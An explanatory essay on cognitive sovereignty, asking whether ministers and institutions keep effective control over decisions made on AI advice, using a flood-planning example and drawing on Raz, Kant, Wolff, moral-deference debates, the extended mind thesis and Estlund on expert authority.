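# Cognitive sovereignty: whether humans can remain in charge of decisions when they depend on AI advice

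## What does cognitive sovereignty mean?

Cognitive sovereignty is the ability of a person or institution to keep making its own judgements and decisions while using artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists, educators, security scholars and lawyers use the phrase or similar ones, but they do not all mean the same thing. Most of these uses reflect a worry that people could keep the right to decide while AI makes the decisions in practice. *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) describes an approaching point at which machines could take over "key decision-making across global society". Such a handover would not require a change in any law, and people could still be signing every document when it happened.

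Suppose a river is rising and an interior minister spends ten minutes reading a forty-page crisis plan. An AI system drafted it overnight from gauge readings, maps and insurance records. The plan is to open a dyke and flood farmland to save a city downstream. The summary is clear, the recommended option looks sensible, and she signs.

The minister has *formal authority*, the legally recognised right to make the decision and the duty to answer for it, in parliament or in court if the farmers sue. It is harder to say whether she has *effective control*. A decision-maker has effective control when the decision depends on her own aims and judgement and would change if they changed. Suppose the minister had cared twice as much about the villages behind the dyke, or had doubted the flood forecast. If she would still have signed the same forty pages, because nothing in them showed her where her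 concern applied, she has formal authority but little effective control.

The ten minutes alone don't show whether the minister made the decision. She may have spent the spring rehearsing floods with her staff and deciding what she would sacrifice for what, so that she only needs to check the draft against those choices. Another minister could study a plan for ten hours and still decide very little, because someone else had already cut the options down to one. Signing without deciding is also much older than AI, since officials have always drafted plans for hurried ministers. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) makes a similar distinction for company boards. In that paper, forming a judgement means working out what is happening, what matters and what action is warranted. A person can do some of that work without any executive authority, whereas the minister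 has full authority but has done little of the work.

### How an adviser shapes a decision that someone else makes

Making a decision involves setting an aim, describing the situation, producing options, choosing among them and revising the choice when things change. An adviser can shape the result at each stage, including those that people don't usually think of as deciding.

An official gave the system the aim of limiting deaths and economic damage. The software measured damage by insured value because that was the figure in the records, so flooding uninsured farmhouses counted as almost no damage. Nobody adopted that as policy, and the minister might well have objected if anyone had asked her.

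The description of the situation comes next. The summary puts the chance that the city's defences will fail by morning at 70 per cent. That figure depends on choices about which gauges to trust and which past floods to compare with this one. The minister could ask her own hydrologist for a second opinion, but a hydrologist who reads the same screen will probably give her the same figure. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on AI in warfare, makes this point about military commanders, whose oversight may be an illusion if they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

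The plan contains three *courses of action*, the military term for the worked-out options a staff offers a commander. A fourth, which would have moved people out of the low districts by rail and left the dyke shut, scored badly on cost and was dropped before anyone saw it. Stanford FSI's essay argues that a system which controls the number and variety of choices can steer people towards ones they would not have reached independently, often without their knowing. It also equates losing control over the choices with losing control over reasoning itself, which seems too strong. The minister can still ask what else the staff considered, as a good minister does, but she has to suspect that something is missing and have time to ask.

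Choosing gets much more attention than revising, but an AI adviser can influence both. It has some influence over the choice through the order of the options, the word "recommended" and a signature page that already names one of them. It can also affect whether the decision is revised. Suppose a minister has decided to open a dyke, but by noon the rain has stopped and the dyke may no longer need opening. Whether she reconsiders depends on whether the news reaches her. If the same AI system filters the gauge readings, a threshold in its settings determines whether she hears about the change.

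A leader can stay in control while a machine does most of the work. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) distinguishes executing a step from governing the activity, which means deciding the goals, the criteria, the next step, the stopping point and the final judgement. Someone who hands over the searching, calculating and drafting can still govern, while someone who does most of the steps by hand may be working on a problem, and towards a standard of success, that an AI supplied. Ru offers this as a framework for research to test, but it fits the flood example well. If the minister had chosen the measure of damage and asked for the discarded options, she would still have been in charge of the plan even if the system had written every word.

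It also shows the limits of the usual safeguard, a *human in the loop*, which means that a system's recommendation takes effect only after a person approves it. The minister was in the loop, and until she signed, she could have used an *override*, a human decision to reject or change the recommendation. Both safeguards protect only the choosing stage. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds that a human can be nominally in the loop while an outside supplier in effect determines the options, the model's behaviour or the limits on its use.

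### Four uses of the term

Konigsberg's *Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) gives the fullest definition, describing it as the capacity to maintain genuine authorship over the process by which one arrives at beliefs, judgements and conclusions. The paper divides this capacity into three abilities. *Displacement detection* is noticing when a tool is constructing one's reasoning rather than supplying material to work through. *Process connection* is staying engaged with how a conclusion forms, including the evidence, the uncertainty and the effort. *Authorship discrimination* is distinguishing conclusions one reached from those one absorbed and approved afterwards because they were coherent or agreeable. A person can have some of these abilities and lack others. One of Konigsberg's examples is a person who reasons well unaided but, on rereading a legal brief written with AI, cannot say which arguments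 were their own.

Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, use the term for "the intellectual independence to govern, not just operate, our cognitive tools". They contrast it with the hollowed mind, a state of dependency in which answers come so easily that people skip the effort they would have learned from. They write about education, and they do not treat sovereignty as good in all circumstances. They think delegating can be entirely rational when the goal is a discrete result, such as routine code, but defeats the purpose when the goal is to build one's own knowledge. They say the principle extends to teams and institutions but do not work out how, so citing them on ministers or generals goes beyond their argument.

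*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) defines cognitive sovereignty as the ability of individuals, groups and nations to keep their thinking autonomous and their identity free from substantial shaping by outside systems. Brcic is concerned about AI memory. An assistant that remembers years of conversation becomes more useful and harder to leave with each exchange, and a foreign company or government that holds such memories for millions of people could influence how they think. He wants laws that let users take the memory with them when they leave.

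Brcic's paper also illustrates the authorship problem. Near the beginning, he writes that he co-wrote the essay with his assistant. In the acknowledgements, he calls the language model a productivity tool, not a co-author, and claims the concept, arguments and conclusions as his own. These statements are compatible if he governed the work and the assistant carried out parts of it. Readers cannot check this, and Konigsberg would say that Brcic himself might find it hard to tell.

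Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, uses the phrase in a much more physical sense, to mean the capacity of a state or individual to protect neural processes against unauthorised modulation from outside. The threat is an attack through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Carter examines Singapore, which regulates data, medical devices and computer networks with some rigour, and finds that each regulator would miss a device that kept its data encrypted and caused no injury but still shifted what its user wants.

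These accounts differ most in where they locate the threat. Carter is concerned with an intruder, and Brcic with a powerful owner of other people's memories. For Konigsberg and the Kleins, the threat requires no adversary, only a tool that is easy to use. The flood plan belongs with this last group, as do most decisions that people make on AI advice. From here on, this report therefore uses "cognitive sovereignty" as the opening sentence defined it, to mean authorship of judgements and decisions by people and institutions such as ministries, armies and firms. Interference with neurons and the preservation of national identity are separate subjects.

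*The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as an organisation's ability to control its own AI infrastructure, data, models and governance policies instead of relying entirely on outside providers. This control affects whether an institution could carry on if a supplier withdrew, but it does not guarantee good habits of judgement, because managers at a firm that owns all its servers can still approve whatever its AI systems produce.

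### An older phrase and an older right

The phrase "cognitive sovereignty" is decades older than the recent papers on it. Brcic and Carter each write that they introduce the concept, and Konigsberg presents it as a new and distinct construct, while acknowledging that Klein and Klein had used the term before him. The phrase appears in the English edition of *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992), a classic of sociology first published in German in 1986. Beck was writing about people who learn that there is DDT in their tea and formaldehyde in their cake. They cannot taste either substance or work out what dose would harm them. They depend on experts, who disagree, and so "they lose an essential part of their cognitive sovereignty".

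Beck may not have been the first to use the phrase either. But the passage is useful for more than dating it, because it describes the minister's predicament without involving a computer. Someone has a large stake in a question she cannot answer, and must rely on a source she cannot check. The recent papers supplied their own definitions, but the phrase and the problem of depending on knowledge that one cannot assess both existed before them.

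According to the ethicist Marcello Ienca's *On Neurorights* (2021), the related idea of *cognitive liberty* entered the debate on neuroscience and law in the early 2000s, when Wrye Sententia defined it as the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and thought processes. Jan-Christoph Bublitz later argued that the law should recognise it as a basic human right that secures "an individual's sovereignty over her mind". Ienca traces the idea back to Milton, who wrote of the freedom of the mind in the seventeenth century, and Mill, who declared in the nineteenth that the individual is sovereign over "his own body and mind". Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects freedom of thought, and the UN Human Rights Committee allows no limits on it. In 2017 Ienca and Roberto Andorno put cognitive liberty first among four proposed "neurorights", alongside mental privacy,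 mental integrity and psychological continuity.

Cognitive liberty is a right that other people can violate, for example by scanning a prisoner's brain without consent. Nobody violated the minister's rights. She asked for the plan, was free to reject it, and would have been annoyed if someone had taken it away. A person can have complete cognitive liberty and still choose to stop thinking about a subject. Kant, whom Konigsberg claims as a predecessor, is more relevant to that possibility. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he described people who remain under the guidance of others although they are able to use their own understanding, and he blamed a lack of resolve.

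### Is it a separate ability?

Psychology and philosophy already have several terms for thinking well, so a new one needs a justification. Konigsberg argues for "cognitive sovereignty" by contrasting it with the existing terms.

Critical thinking is the ability to analyse arguments, weigh evidence and spot fallacies. Konigsberg imagines a policy analyst who has an AI draft a position paper. She reads it, finds the arguments and evidence sound, and approves it. She has thought critically about the paper, but she did not produce its reasoning and might not be able to build the same case unaided. Konigsberg asks whether she made the argument or is only approving it, which is a separate question from whether the argument is valid.

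Metacognition is knowledge and regulation of one's own thinking. Cognitive sovereignty is about whether a person is doing the thinking themselves, rather than how well they are thinking. Someone could usually judge their own performance well and still lose track of which ideas came from the AI.

Epistemic agency, the capacity to act as an agent in forming one's own beliefs, is the concept closest to cognitive sovereignty. A person who asks an AI for the strongest objections to a theory and then evaluates the replies is exercising a good deal of epistemic agency. Konigsberg thinks this person may still lack cognitive sovereignty, for instance if they cannot tell afterwards which conclusions were theirs, or if they feel confident because the text was fluent. He makes a similar point about intellectual autonomy, the disposition to think for oneself. Traditional threats to it, such as propaganda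 and peer pressure, are at least visible, whereas an AI's answer feels like help because the user asked for it and it is often written in something like the user's own voice.

These contrasts have some merit, especially the one with critical thinking, but Konigsberg's definition combines two requirements that the minister's case separates. His three abilities are largely about awareness: noticing, staying engaged, and telling one's own conclusions from borrowed ones. Elsewhere, in replying to the objection that an AI might be part of its user's extended mind, he makes sovereignty depend on whether the person could still do the thinking without the tool. The minister knows that an AI wrote the plan, but this awareness doesn't give her control, because it doesn't help her find the rail evacuation that the plan left out. Requiring unaided ability would be too strict, since no minister has ever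 been able to model a river, and if that disqualifies her, nobody who took expert advice was ever sovereign. Konigsberg could answer that he means physicians, lawyers and students in their own fields, and he does allow that sovereignty may vary by domain. He also accepts that adopting an AI's reasoning can be entirely rational for someone who is competent to evaluate it, understands the system's limits and chooses deliberately. For decisions by leaders and institutions, effective control is the more useful test, because it concerns what the decision depends on, regardless of who did the reasoning.

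Effective control may also be easier to study than cognitive sovereignty. Konigsberg acknowledges that no instrument yet measures cognitive sovereignty and that none of the experiments he reviews measures it directly. Self-report alone is not enough, because part of the ability is noticing its own decline, and the people who have lost most of it may be the last to know. He also concedes that the value he places on independent thought may reflect a particular culture. If the construct turns out to be reducible to existing ones, or to predict nothing, he says the concerns behind it would not justify the responses that schools and institutions might otherwise make. Effective control has no agreed scale either, but a researcher can test it from outside by changing the minister's instructions or planting an error in the draft and seeing whether the decision changes.

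### Words for relying on a machine

*Cognitive offloading* is using an external tool to do part of one's mental work, such as writing a shopping list or asking a chatbot for a negotiating strategy. Klein and Klein think comparing AI to older tools works when people use it to carry out procedures or look things up, but is misleading when they offload the reasoning that draws a conclusion from evidence. Konigsberg explains the difference with a calculator. Its user still decides what to calculate, why it matters and what the result means, whereas a person who asks AI for a finished argument hands over those decisions too.

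Offloading may lead to *deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that exercised it. Klein and Klein note that people who rely heavily on satellite navigation tend to do worse on spatial tasks. This correlation may arise partly because people with a bad sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation. Deskilling also takes time, so a ministry could offload its flood planning for years before the system failed and people discovered what the staff had forgotten.

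*Deference* is adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser gave it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. It can be sensible, as when a minister accepts a flood forecast because she knows the forecasting system was right about the last thirty floods. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The minister shows this bias if a village mayor calls to say the river is falling and she dismisses the call because her screen shows it rising. The two can look identical from outside, because in both cases she does what the machine recommends. They differ in whether she had grounds for trusting it and whether contrary evidence could still have changed her mind. The researchers Shaw and Nave use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is more complete than a bias.

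In the hopeful case, called *complementarity*, a human and an AI together decide better than either would alone. The minister might know which villages will refuse to leave, and the system might know when the water will reach them. Her judgement then improves the result, which is an obvious reason to keep using it. Where the system alone would do better than the two together, her overrides make the result worse on average, which in a flood may mean more deaths. A minister who still wants to use her own judgement then has to be able to give some other reason for it.

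## Is anything lost by following advice better than one's own judgement?

The first argument for deferring to a better adviser is that it leads to more correct decisions. Suppose the flood minister faces a hundred yes-or-no questions during her time in office, such as whether a particular dyke will hold until morning. She would get 70 right on her own and 90 by always following her AI adviser. If she hears the adviser out but follows her own view whenever they disagree, she still gets 70, because she always gives the answer she already had.

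The table shows how the hundred questions divide if the two make mistakes independently, meaning that neither is more likely to get a question wrong when the other does.

| | Minister right | Minister wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 63 | 27 |
| Adviser wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of them, so an override has about a one in five chance of being correct. If she tossed a coin to settle each disagreement, she could expect a score of 80. The independence assumption affects how often they disagree. But however their mistakes overlap, she would get 20 fewer questions right by always overriding the adviser than by always following the advice, because the questions that only the adviser gets right outnumber those that only she gets right by 20.

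Her own opinion is still useful. On the 66 questions where she and the adviser agree, their answer is right 63 times, or about 95 per cent, so she can worry less when they agree. She can also do better by overriding the adviser if she has reason to think it is more likely wrong than right this time, but their disagreement alone is not enough reason. She needs further evidence that is about four times as likely to turn up when the adviser is wrong as when it is right, which might be a phone call from an engineer standing on the dyke.

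### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on reasoning of this kind. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks whether "subjecting one's will to that of another" can be justified. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is justified by helping the people who follow it do what they already had reason to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the theory's three claims. Under the *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepted the first person's directives as binding than if she tried to follow those reasons directly. The *dependence thesis* requires the authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.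 Under the *pre-emption thesis*, a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, so she may still think about them but doesn't act on them.

Pre-emption is the hardest of the three to accept, because it seems more natural to treat an expert's word as one strong piece of evidence among others. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) presents Raz's argument against this at length. Suppose a person makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight. Her error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight tips the balance, but stays as high as it was in cases where she still goes against the authority. She reaches the authority's level only by letting its judgement replace hers altogether. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who extended Raz's theory from actions to beliefs, adds evidence from experiments in which a light flashes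 green 75 per cent of the time. Rats learn to pick green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. Humans pick green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5 per cent of the time if the flashes come in random order.

One of Lackey's objections is that the rats do well because they always pick green, and a person could always follow an expert without replacing her own reasons, just by giving the expert's word enough weight to outweigh them every time. Another is that some policies work better than always following the expert, such as following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong. Raz can answer that his argument explicitly assumes "no other relevant information", and given that assumption his arithmetic is correct. But ministers often do have other information, as in the example of the engineer on the dyke.

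Lackey also asks what happens when an authority gives an outrageous order. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answers that the patient trusts her own belief about pills more than her belief in the doctor, so the doctor loses the status of an authority. Lackey replies that the order can only seem crazy to someone who is still weighing it against what she knows about pills, and pre-emption was supposed to set that knowledge aside. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrower version, in which laypeople should not use their own *domain-specific* reasons against an expert. A patient could still object that the doctor was drunk or had a financial interest in the pills. It is less clear that this version deals with the 4,000 pills, since the objection to swallowing them is itself medical, even though it requires only very basic knowledge.

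Raz allows exceptions too, but only in clear cases, so that people don't have to deliberate every time. A minister who followed Raz would behave much like one who followed Lackey and gave a good forecaster enormous weight. But Lackey's minister would still form her own view of the evidence, which she would need if she ever had to decide whether to keep the forecaster.

The service conception also justifies authority only for the people and subjects where following would do better, so the minister might owe deference on river levels but not on how to talk to frightened villagers. Stephen Darwall, one of Raz's critics, doubts that it establishes authority at all. He imagines a client who would do better by following every instruction from her financial adviser. She may be foolish to ignore him, but she isn't accountable to him for it. An AI adviser seems to be in the same position. Its accuracy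 can give the minister a good reason to follow it without giving it a right to her obedience. Whether greater wisdom could ever give a machine a right to rule a political community is a further question.

This all assumes the minister knows that the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but something like it seems necessary for advice from AI. After thirty floods, the minister can check how often the adviser was right about whether a dyke would hold. But a twenty-year plan for moving people off the flood plain produces one result, long after the minister has retired, and nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out. Leaders spend much of their time on other questions like this,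 while the arithmetic is strongest for questions that come up often and get clear answers.

Under Raz's own *independence condition*, it is sometimes more important that people act on their own understanding than that they get the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would choose for himself, and of someone who would buy a parent a better present by following a friend's orders. Most people would want to make those choices themselves, even if they chose slightly worse. But the condition fits a flood poorly, because farmers who lost their cattle would care more about that loss than about whether the minister had used her own judgement.

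### Kant and Wolff on judging for oneself

Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* makes the best-known case against letting others think for you. It mocks the person who has a book to understand for him, a spiritual adviser to have a conscience for him and a doctor to judge his diet, and who says "I need not think, so long as I can pay". The description closely fits someone who pays for a chatbot. But Kant blames only people who could think for themselves, so by his standard a minister who cannot model a river does nothing shameful when she asks for a forecast. His criticism would apply more if she were able to decide which trade-offs to make, but left them to the AI's draft because she was tired.

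Kant also thinks that the dangers of walking unaided are exaggerated, since people would learn "after a few falls". But people learn from falls when the falls are small and they are the ones who get hurt, and in the minister's case other people would drown. Kant does not ask people in office to act on their own judgement all the time either. He writes that an officer on duty must obey an order and may then criticise it in print as a man of learning.

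The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff is stricter. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), he says that people take responsibility for their actions only if they make the final decision about how to act themselves. An autonomous person can listen to advice, but has to determine for himself whether it is good. Wolff says that such a person learns about his moral obligations as one mathematician learns from another, by following a proof he didn't think of, rather than as people learn from an explorer, whose reports of distant places they have to take on trust.

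Wolff then concedes that when he puts himself in the hands of his doctor, he gives up his autonomy about his health, and that it is reasonable for him to do so. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. This is odd if autonomy is everyone's primary obligation, as he also says, because people could set it aside whenever someone else knows more. But he doesn't allow them to set aside responsibility. A person who follows someone else's commands without thinking has forfeited his autonomy and remains responsible for what he does. This is uncomfortable for the minister, who would still be to blame for a decision even if she handed over the judgement.

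In Wolff's example of a sinking ship, the captain is giving orders about the lifeboats and everyone is obeying. Wolff thinks a passenger who goes along because confusion would lead to deaths is not submitting to the captain's authority. She does what the captain says for her own reason, and would do the same if everyone were following another passenger's orders instead. A minister who follows a forecast because she has checked its record also seems to be acting for her own reason.

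### Choosing to defer

Raz's defenders make a similar reply to Wolff. They argue that a person can decide, on reflection, that she will do better in some area by not deliberating case by case. She exercises her autonomy when she adopts that policy and doesn't need to exercise it again each time she follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from a bolder reply, which drops the duty of autonomy. On that view, it is enough that the authority reliably connects people's actions with good reasons, even if they don't know what the reasons are. Anyone who accepts the bolder reply can value cognitive sovereignty only as a means to good results. On the milder reply, a minister who defers to advice remains in charge as long as the choice to defer is really hers.

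Harry Frankfurt's work on free will helps explain what "really hers" might mean. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a craving for a cigarette, from second-order desires about which of those to act on. A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke, but smokes anyway, is not fully doing what he wants. Konigsberg applies this distinction to thinking, since a person can want to be someone who reasons things through and can notice when she has stopped. By the same logic, a minister could examine how she uses her adviser and approve of it, which would make her deference really hers.

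Her approval is weaker evidence than it looks, though. After ten years with the system, she may approve of it because she no longer remembers working any other way, or because it drafts the reports she reads about its performance. Lackey raises this problem for Zagzebski's view that people can justify trusting an authority by conscientiously reflecting on it. Someone who grew up in a cult can reflect conscientiously and still conclude that the cult is trustworthy, because their reflection relies on beliefs the cult gave them. Teachings survive this kind of reflection better in more insular groups. An adviser that filters most of what a minister reads could put her in a similar position, even if nobody intended it.

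A minister's free choice to defer to an adviser in the first year doesn't make her deference in the tenth year her own. The choice has to stay open to revision. Kant allows a person to postpone thinking for himself about something he ought to know, but only for a limited period. He says that a synod of clergymen cannot bind its successors to a fixed creed, even if parliaments ratify the contract. A people might adopt a fixed order for a short, specified time while it looked for something better, provided that anyone could publicly criticise the arrangement in the meantime. By the same reasoning, deference to an adviser should have a time limit, and people should be free to criticise it before then. The minister also needs independent evidence about the adviser, and someone who can act on it. Lackey points out that people who stop gathering evidence because they have an authority are left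 with very little if they ever reject that authority.

Suppose that in April the minister signs an instruction to follow the system's forecasts of river levels until the end of October. Her hydrologist has to write down his own prediction before he looks at the screen, and the instruction lapses if the system is wrong by half a metre twice. On the night of the flood she accepts the forecast without deliberating. She still has effective control over how she uses it, because she set the terms, a bad record would end the arrangement, and she still decides what to do about the water. She seems to have lost only the satisfaction of working out the river level herself. Without the hydrologist and the end date, she might get the same forecast and make the same decision, but she would have no way of finding out that she should stop relying on the system. Whether her staff could still cope without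 the system is a separate worry.

### Deferring about right and wrong

Few people object when a minister trusts a forecast, but many more would object if she asked an AI whether it was acceptable to flood three hundred people's homes to protect thirty thousand, and simply believed the answer. Philosophers call relying on another's moral judgement in this way *moral deference*, and they disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it.

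In a 2009 paper, Alison Hills imagined a woman who believes that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so. The woman may well know that it is wrong, but according to Hills she lacks moral understanding. She can't explain why it is wrong, and she wouldn't know what to think about a slightly different case, such as eating oysters. Hills thinks this also affects the worth of what she does. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing, but she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

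In the same year, Sarah McGrath treated the oddness of moral deference as a puzzle. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others do, asking those people should be as ordinary as asking for directions, but it doesn't feel that way. In an earlier paper, which Lackey quotes, McGrath gives a more practical reason for caution. Experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and she says there is none for moral expertise. A forecast can eventually be checked against the river, but there is no similar check on whether the minister was right to flood the villages, so nobody can say that the machine is right about such decisions 90 per cent of the time.

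In some cases, deferring still looks like the decent thing to do. Lackey supposes that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is very good at it. She would do better to take the colleague's word than to weigh it against her own impressions, which are unreliable and might themselves be sexist. She quotes Paulina Sliwa, who says that someone worried about being biased can't fix this by deliberating more, because that deliberation may be biased too.

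David Enoch defends moral deference in general by appealing to the risk to other people. Suppose the minister would wrong somebody in 30 of her next 100 decisions if she relied on her own judgement, but in only 10 if she deferred. If she refuses to defer because she wants to understand morality for herself, 20 more decisions will wrong people. Enoch finds something self-regarding in that, since she would be protecting her own moral achievement by putting others at risk. He can accept that she loses something by deferring, as long as he holds that she should bear that loss herself.

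Enoch seems right about what to do when there is evidence that the adviser is more reliable. McGrath's point limits how often there will be such evidence, but doesn't rule it out. A person may notice that she often disagrees with a friend about moral questions and then, years later, comes to agree with the friend. That is some evidence that the friend is more reliable. The same pattern with an AI adviser would be weaker evidence, because years of the adviser's fluent explanations might have changed her mind.

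Hills's argument is also stronger for ministers than for people making everyday choices for themselves. Lackey gives an example, from a different debate, of a cancer specialist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague has read his scans and told her the diagnosis. She is right, and she knows it, but she can't answer any questions about it. Lackey thinks that an expert who asserts something flatly has to be able to respond to questions and challenges. A minister has a similar duty because of her office. If a farmer asks why the water went over his land instead of someone else's, "the system judged it permissible" gives him no reasoning to challenge. By deferring, the minister has lost the ability to give him an explanation she owed him, even if the judgement was correct.

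### Facts from the machine, values from people

A popular proposal is that AI should supply the facts and humans the values. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, endorse a version in which humans keep goal-setting, normative judgement and value-sensitive decisions, while AI contributes pattern recognition, inference and the exploration of alternatives.

A recommendation already combines a forecast with a judgement about whose losses matter most. Suppose that opening the dyke would certainly save the city but destroy €100 million worth of farmland, while keeping it shut would carry a 70 per cent chance of €500 million worth of damage in the city. The expected damage from keeping it shut is €350 million, so the system recommends opening it. It would have recommended the same at any probability above 20 per cent, because 100 is a fifth of 500. That threshold depends on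 the value judgement that a euro lost in the villages matters as much as a euro lost in the city. If the minister thinks that the villagers' losses should count four times as much, because they are poor and uninsured and have nowhere else to go, the weighted loss from opening the dyke rises to €400 million and the threshold to 80 per cent. The forecast is still 70 per cent, so on the minister's weighting the dyke should stay shut.

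In this case, the division would be easy to restore. The system could report the probability and the threshold separately, and the minister could set the threshold. But a real plan contains hundreds of such choices, including which harms to count at all, and she can't make them all. She can insist on seeing the few that would reverse the recommendation if made differently. That is probably the most that following the slogan can achieve, and the slogan is wrong as a description of what AI advisers do when they recommend something.

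This also shows a gap in the 90 per cent figure. The advice to "open the dyke" is right only given some view of what matters, whereas a forecast is right or wrong whatever anyone wants. A system that values homes by their insurance leaves out reasons that apply to the minister, so by Raz's dependence thesis its recommendation has little authority over her. But Raz's theory concerns the reasons that really apply to her, not her preferences as such, and an adviser could serve those reasons very well while ignoring what she happens to care about. Her decisions might then improve on average, but they would no longer change when her aims did, so she would have lost effective control. Anyone who thinks she should still follow such an adviser has to claim that it knows better than she does what she ought to want, and its record of flood forecasts doesn't support that claim.

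### If the AI is part of the mind

The discussion so far has treated the adviser as separate from the person it advises. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption in 1998 with their *extended mind thesis*, which says that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In their main example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries, just as another visitor would recall it from memory. By their *parity principle*, a process that would count as cognitive inside the head also counts as cognitive outside it, so the address in the notebook is part of what Otto believes.

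If this is right and applies to AI, the idea of cognitive sovereignty faces a serious problem, because a person can't be dominated by, or surrender to, a part of her own mind. When the minister signs the plan, she would be approving her own thoughts. Konigsberg considers this the strongest objection to his concept and gives three replies.

Konigsberg's first reply is that Otto's notebook stores beliefs Otto already had, whereas a language model produces arguments and conclusions that its user never reached and might never have reached. This difference is real, but it doesn't defeat the parity principle, because brains produce new ideas too. People count a solution that comes to them in the shower as their own, even though it wasn't stored in their memory. Konigsberg would do better to rely on Clark and Chalmers's point that Otto consciously endorsed the address when he wrote it down. They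 weren't sure whether a belief requires such endorsement. If it does, the contents of the minister's forty pages don't count as her beliefs until she has understood and accepted them.

The second reply draws on Richard Heersmink, who proposed several measures of how closely a tool is integrated with a mind. Konigsberg thinks AI scores well on reliability, trust and the two-way flow of information, and badly on transparency, since users can't see how it arrived at an answer. But people also can't see how their own memory finds a name, or why a face looks familiar. If opacity were enough to put a process outside the mind, much of what the brain does would be outside it too. Opacity is still a reason to check a tool's record before relying on it.

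In his third reply, Konigsberg says that cognitive sovereignty is about who authors the results of thinking, wherever the thinking happens, and whether the person could still produce them without the tool. The part about authorship succeeds, as Frankfurt's smoker shows. The smoker's craving is in his head and is biologically his, but he can still be at odds with it. If being inside the head doesn't make a desire someone's own in the sense that matters, then being inside an extended mind doesn't make a flood plan the minister's own. She could accept everything Clark and Chalmers say and still need to ask whether the plan would have been different if she had had different aims.

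Being the author of a decision doesn't require being able to manage without the tool. Konigsberg says that people who use notebooks keep their underlying capacity for memory, but Otto carries one because he has lost that capacity. He would be helpless without the notebook, yet he is still plainly the author of his trip to the museum. Being able to do without a tool is still valuable, because tools break and suppliers withdraw them.

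Gutoreva and colleagues go further than Clark and Chalmers and argue that people should model AI as part of the self. They trace a progression from AI as a tool, to a social agent, to part of a person's own cognition. They draw on the biologist Michael Levin's idea that the boundaries of a self can expand or contract with the systems an organism couples to. They conclude that designers should stop trying to control AI from outside and instead design the human and the AI together so that each constrains the other, which they call *co-regulation*.

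Proponents of the combined self still defend most of cognitive sovereignty, even though their view might seem to make it unnecessary. They warn against deskilling and against surrendering judgement to a machine. They fear that users will still believe they understand an answer after losing the ability to audit it, and they want systems to show their sources and uncertainty so that people can check them. This advice makes sense only if it still matters which part of the combined self is doing the judging. They also acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework.

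Proposed measures of how closely a person and an AI have become coupled include how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This would be useful to know, but it can't establish whether the person is the author of those conclusions. A minister who has checked that an AI adviser is good and one who signs whatever it recommends could both agree with it 98% of the time. To tell them apart, one would have to plant an error in the advice or see how each responded when their aims changed.

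## Would a wiser machine have a right to decide for a political community?

Suppose the flood minister's AI adviser does so well for so long that her colleagues propose taking her out of the process. The system would open dykes itself, and farmers would have a legal duty to leave their land when it issued an evacuation order. Unlike the minister, the farmers never chose to defer to the system, so even if it makes the best decisions, they can ask why they have to obey it.

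The American philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowing what should be done does not by itself give someone authority, which he defines as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the *expert/boss fallacy* and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

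The machine would have a better chance of counting as an authority on Raz's account, where the main test is whether the farmers would do better by obeying. Estlund also requires that a justification for political power be acceptable from every *qualified* point of view. This excludes the views of people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others, but it includes many views that are simply mistaken. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that a state may use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

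In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applies this to the proposal that economists should get extra votes. Some reasonable citizens could suspect that the biases of educated voters outweigh the benefits of their education. Estlund's objection requires only that this suspicion be reasonable, even if it is wrong. Landa and Pevnick (2019) distinguish two standard objections. People will reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and even if people agreed, the experts might share a bias that makes their decisions worse.

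Both objections apply to machines. Citizens could disagree about which of several AI systems is wisest, and they could suspect a system of favouring the company that trained it. A long public record might make such doubts unreasonable for river forecasts, but it is much less likely to do so for decisions about whose land to flood because, as McGrath noted, moral expertise is hard to check.

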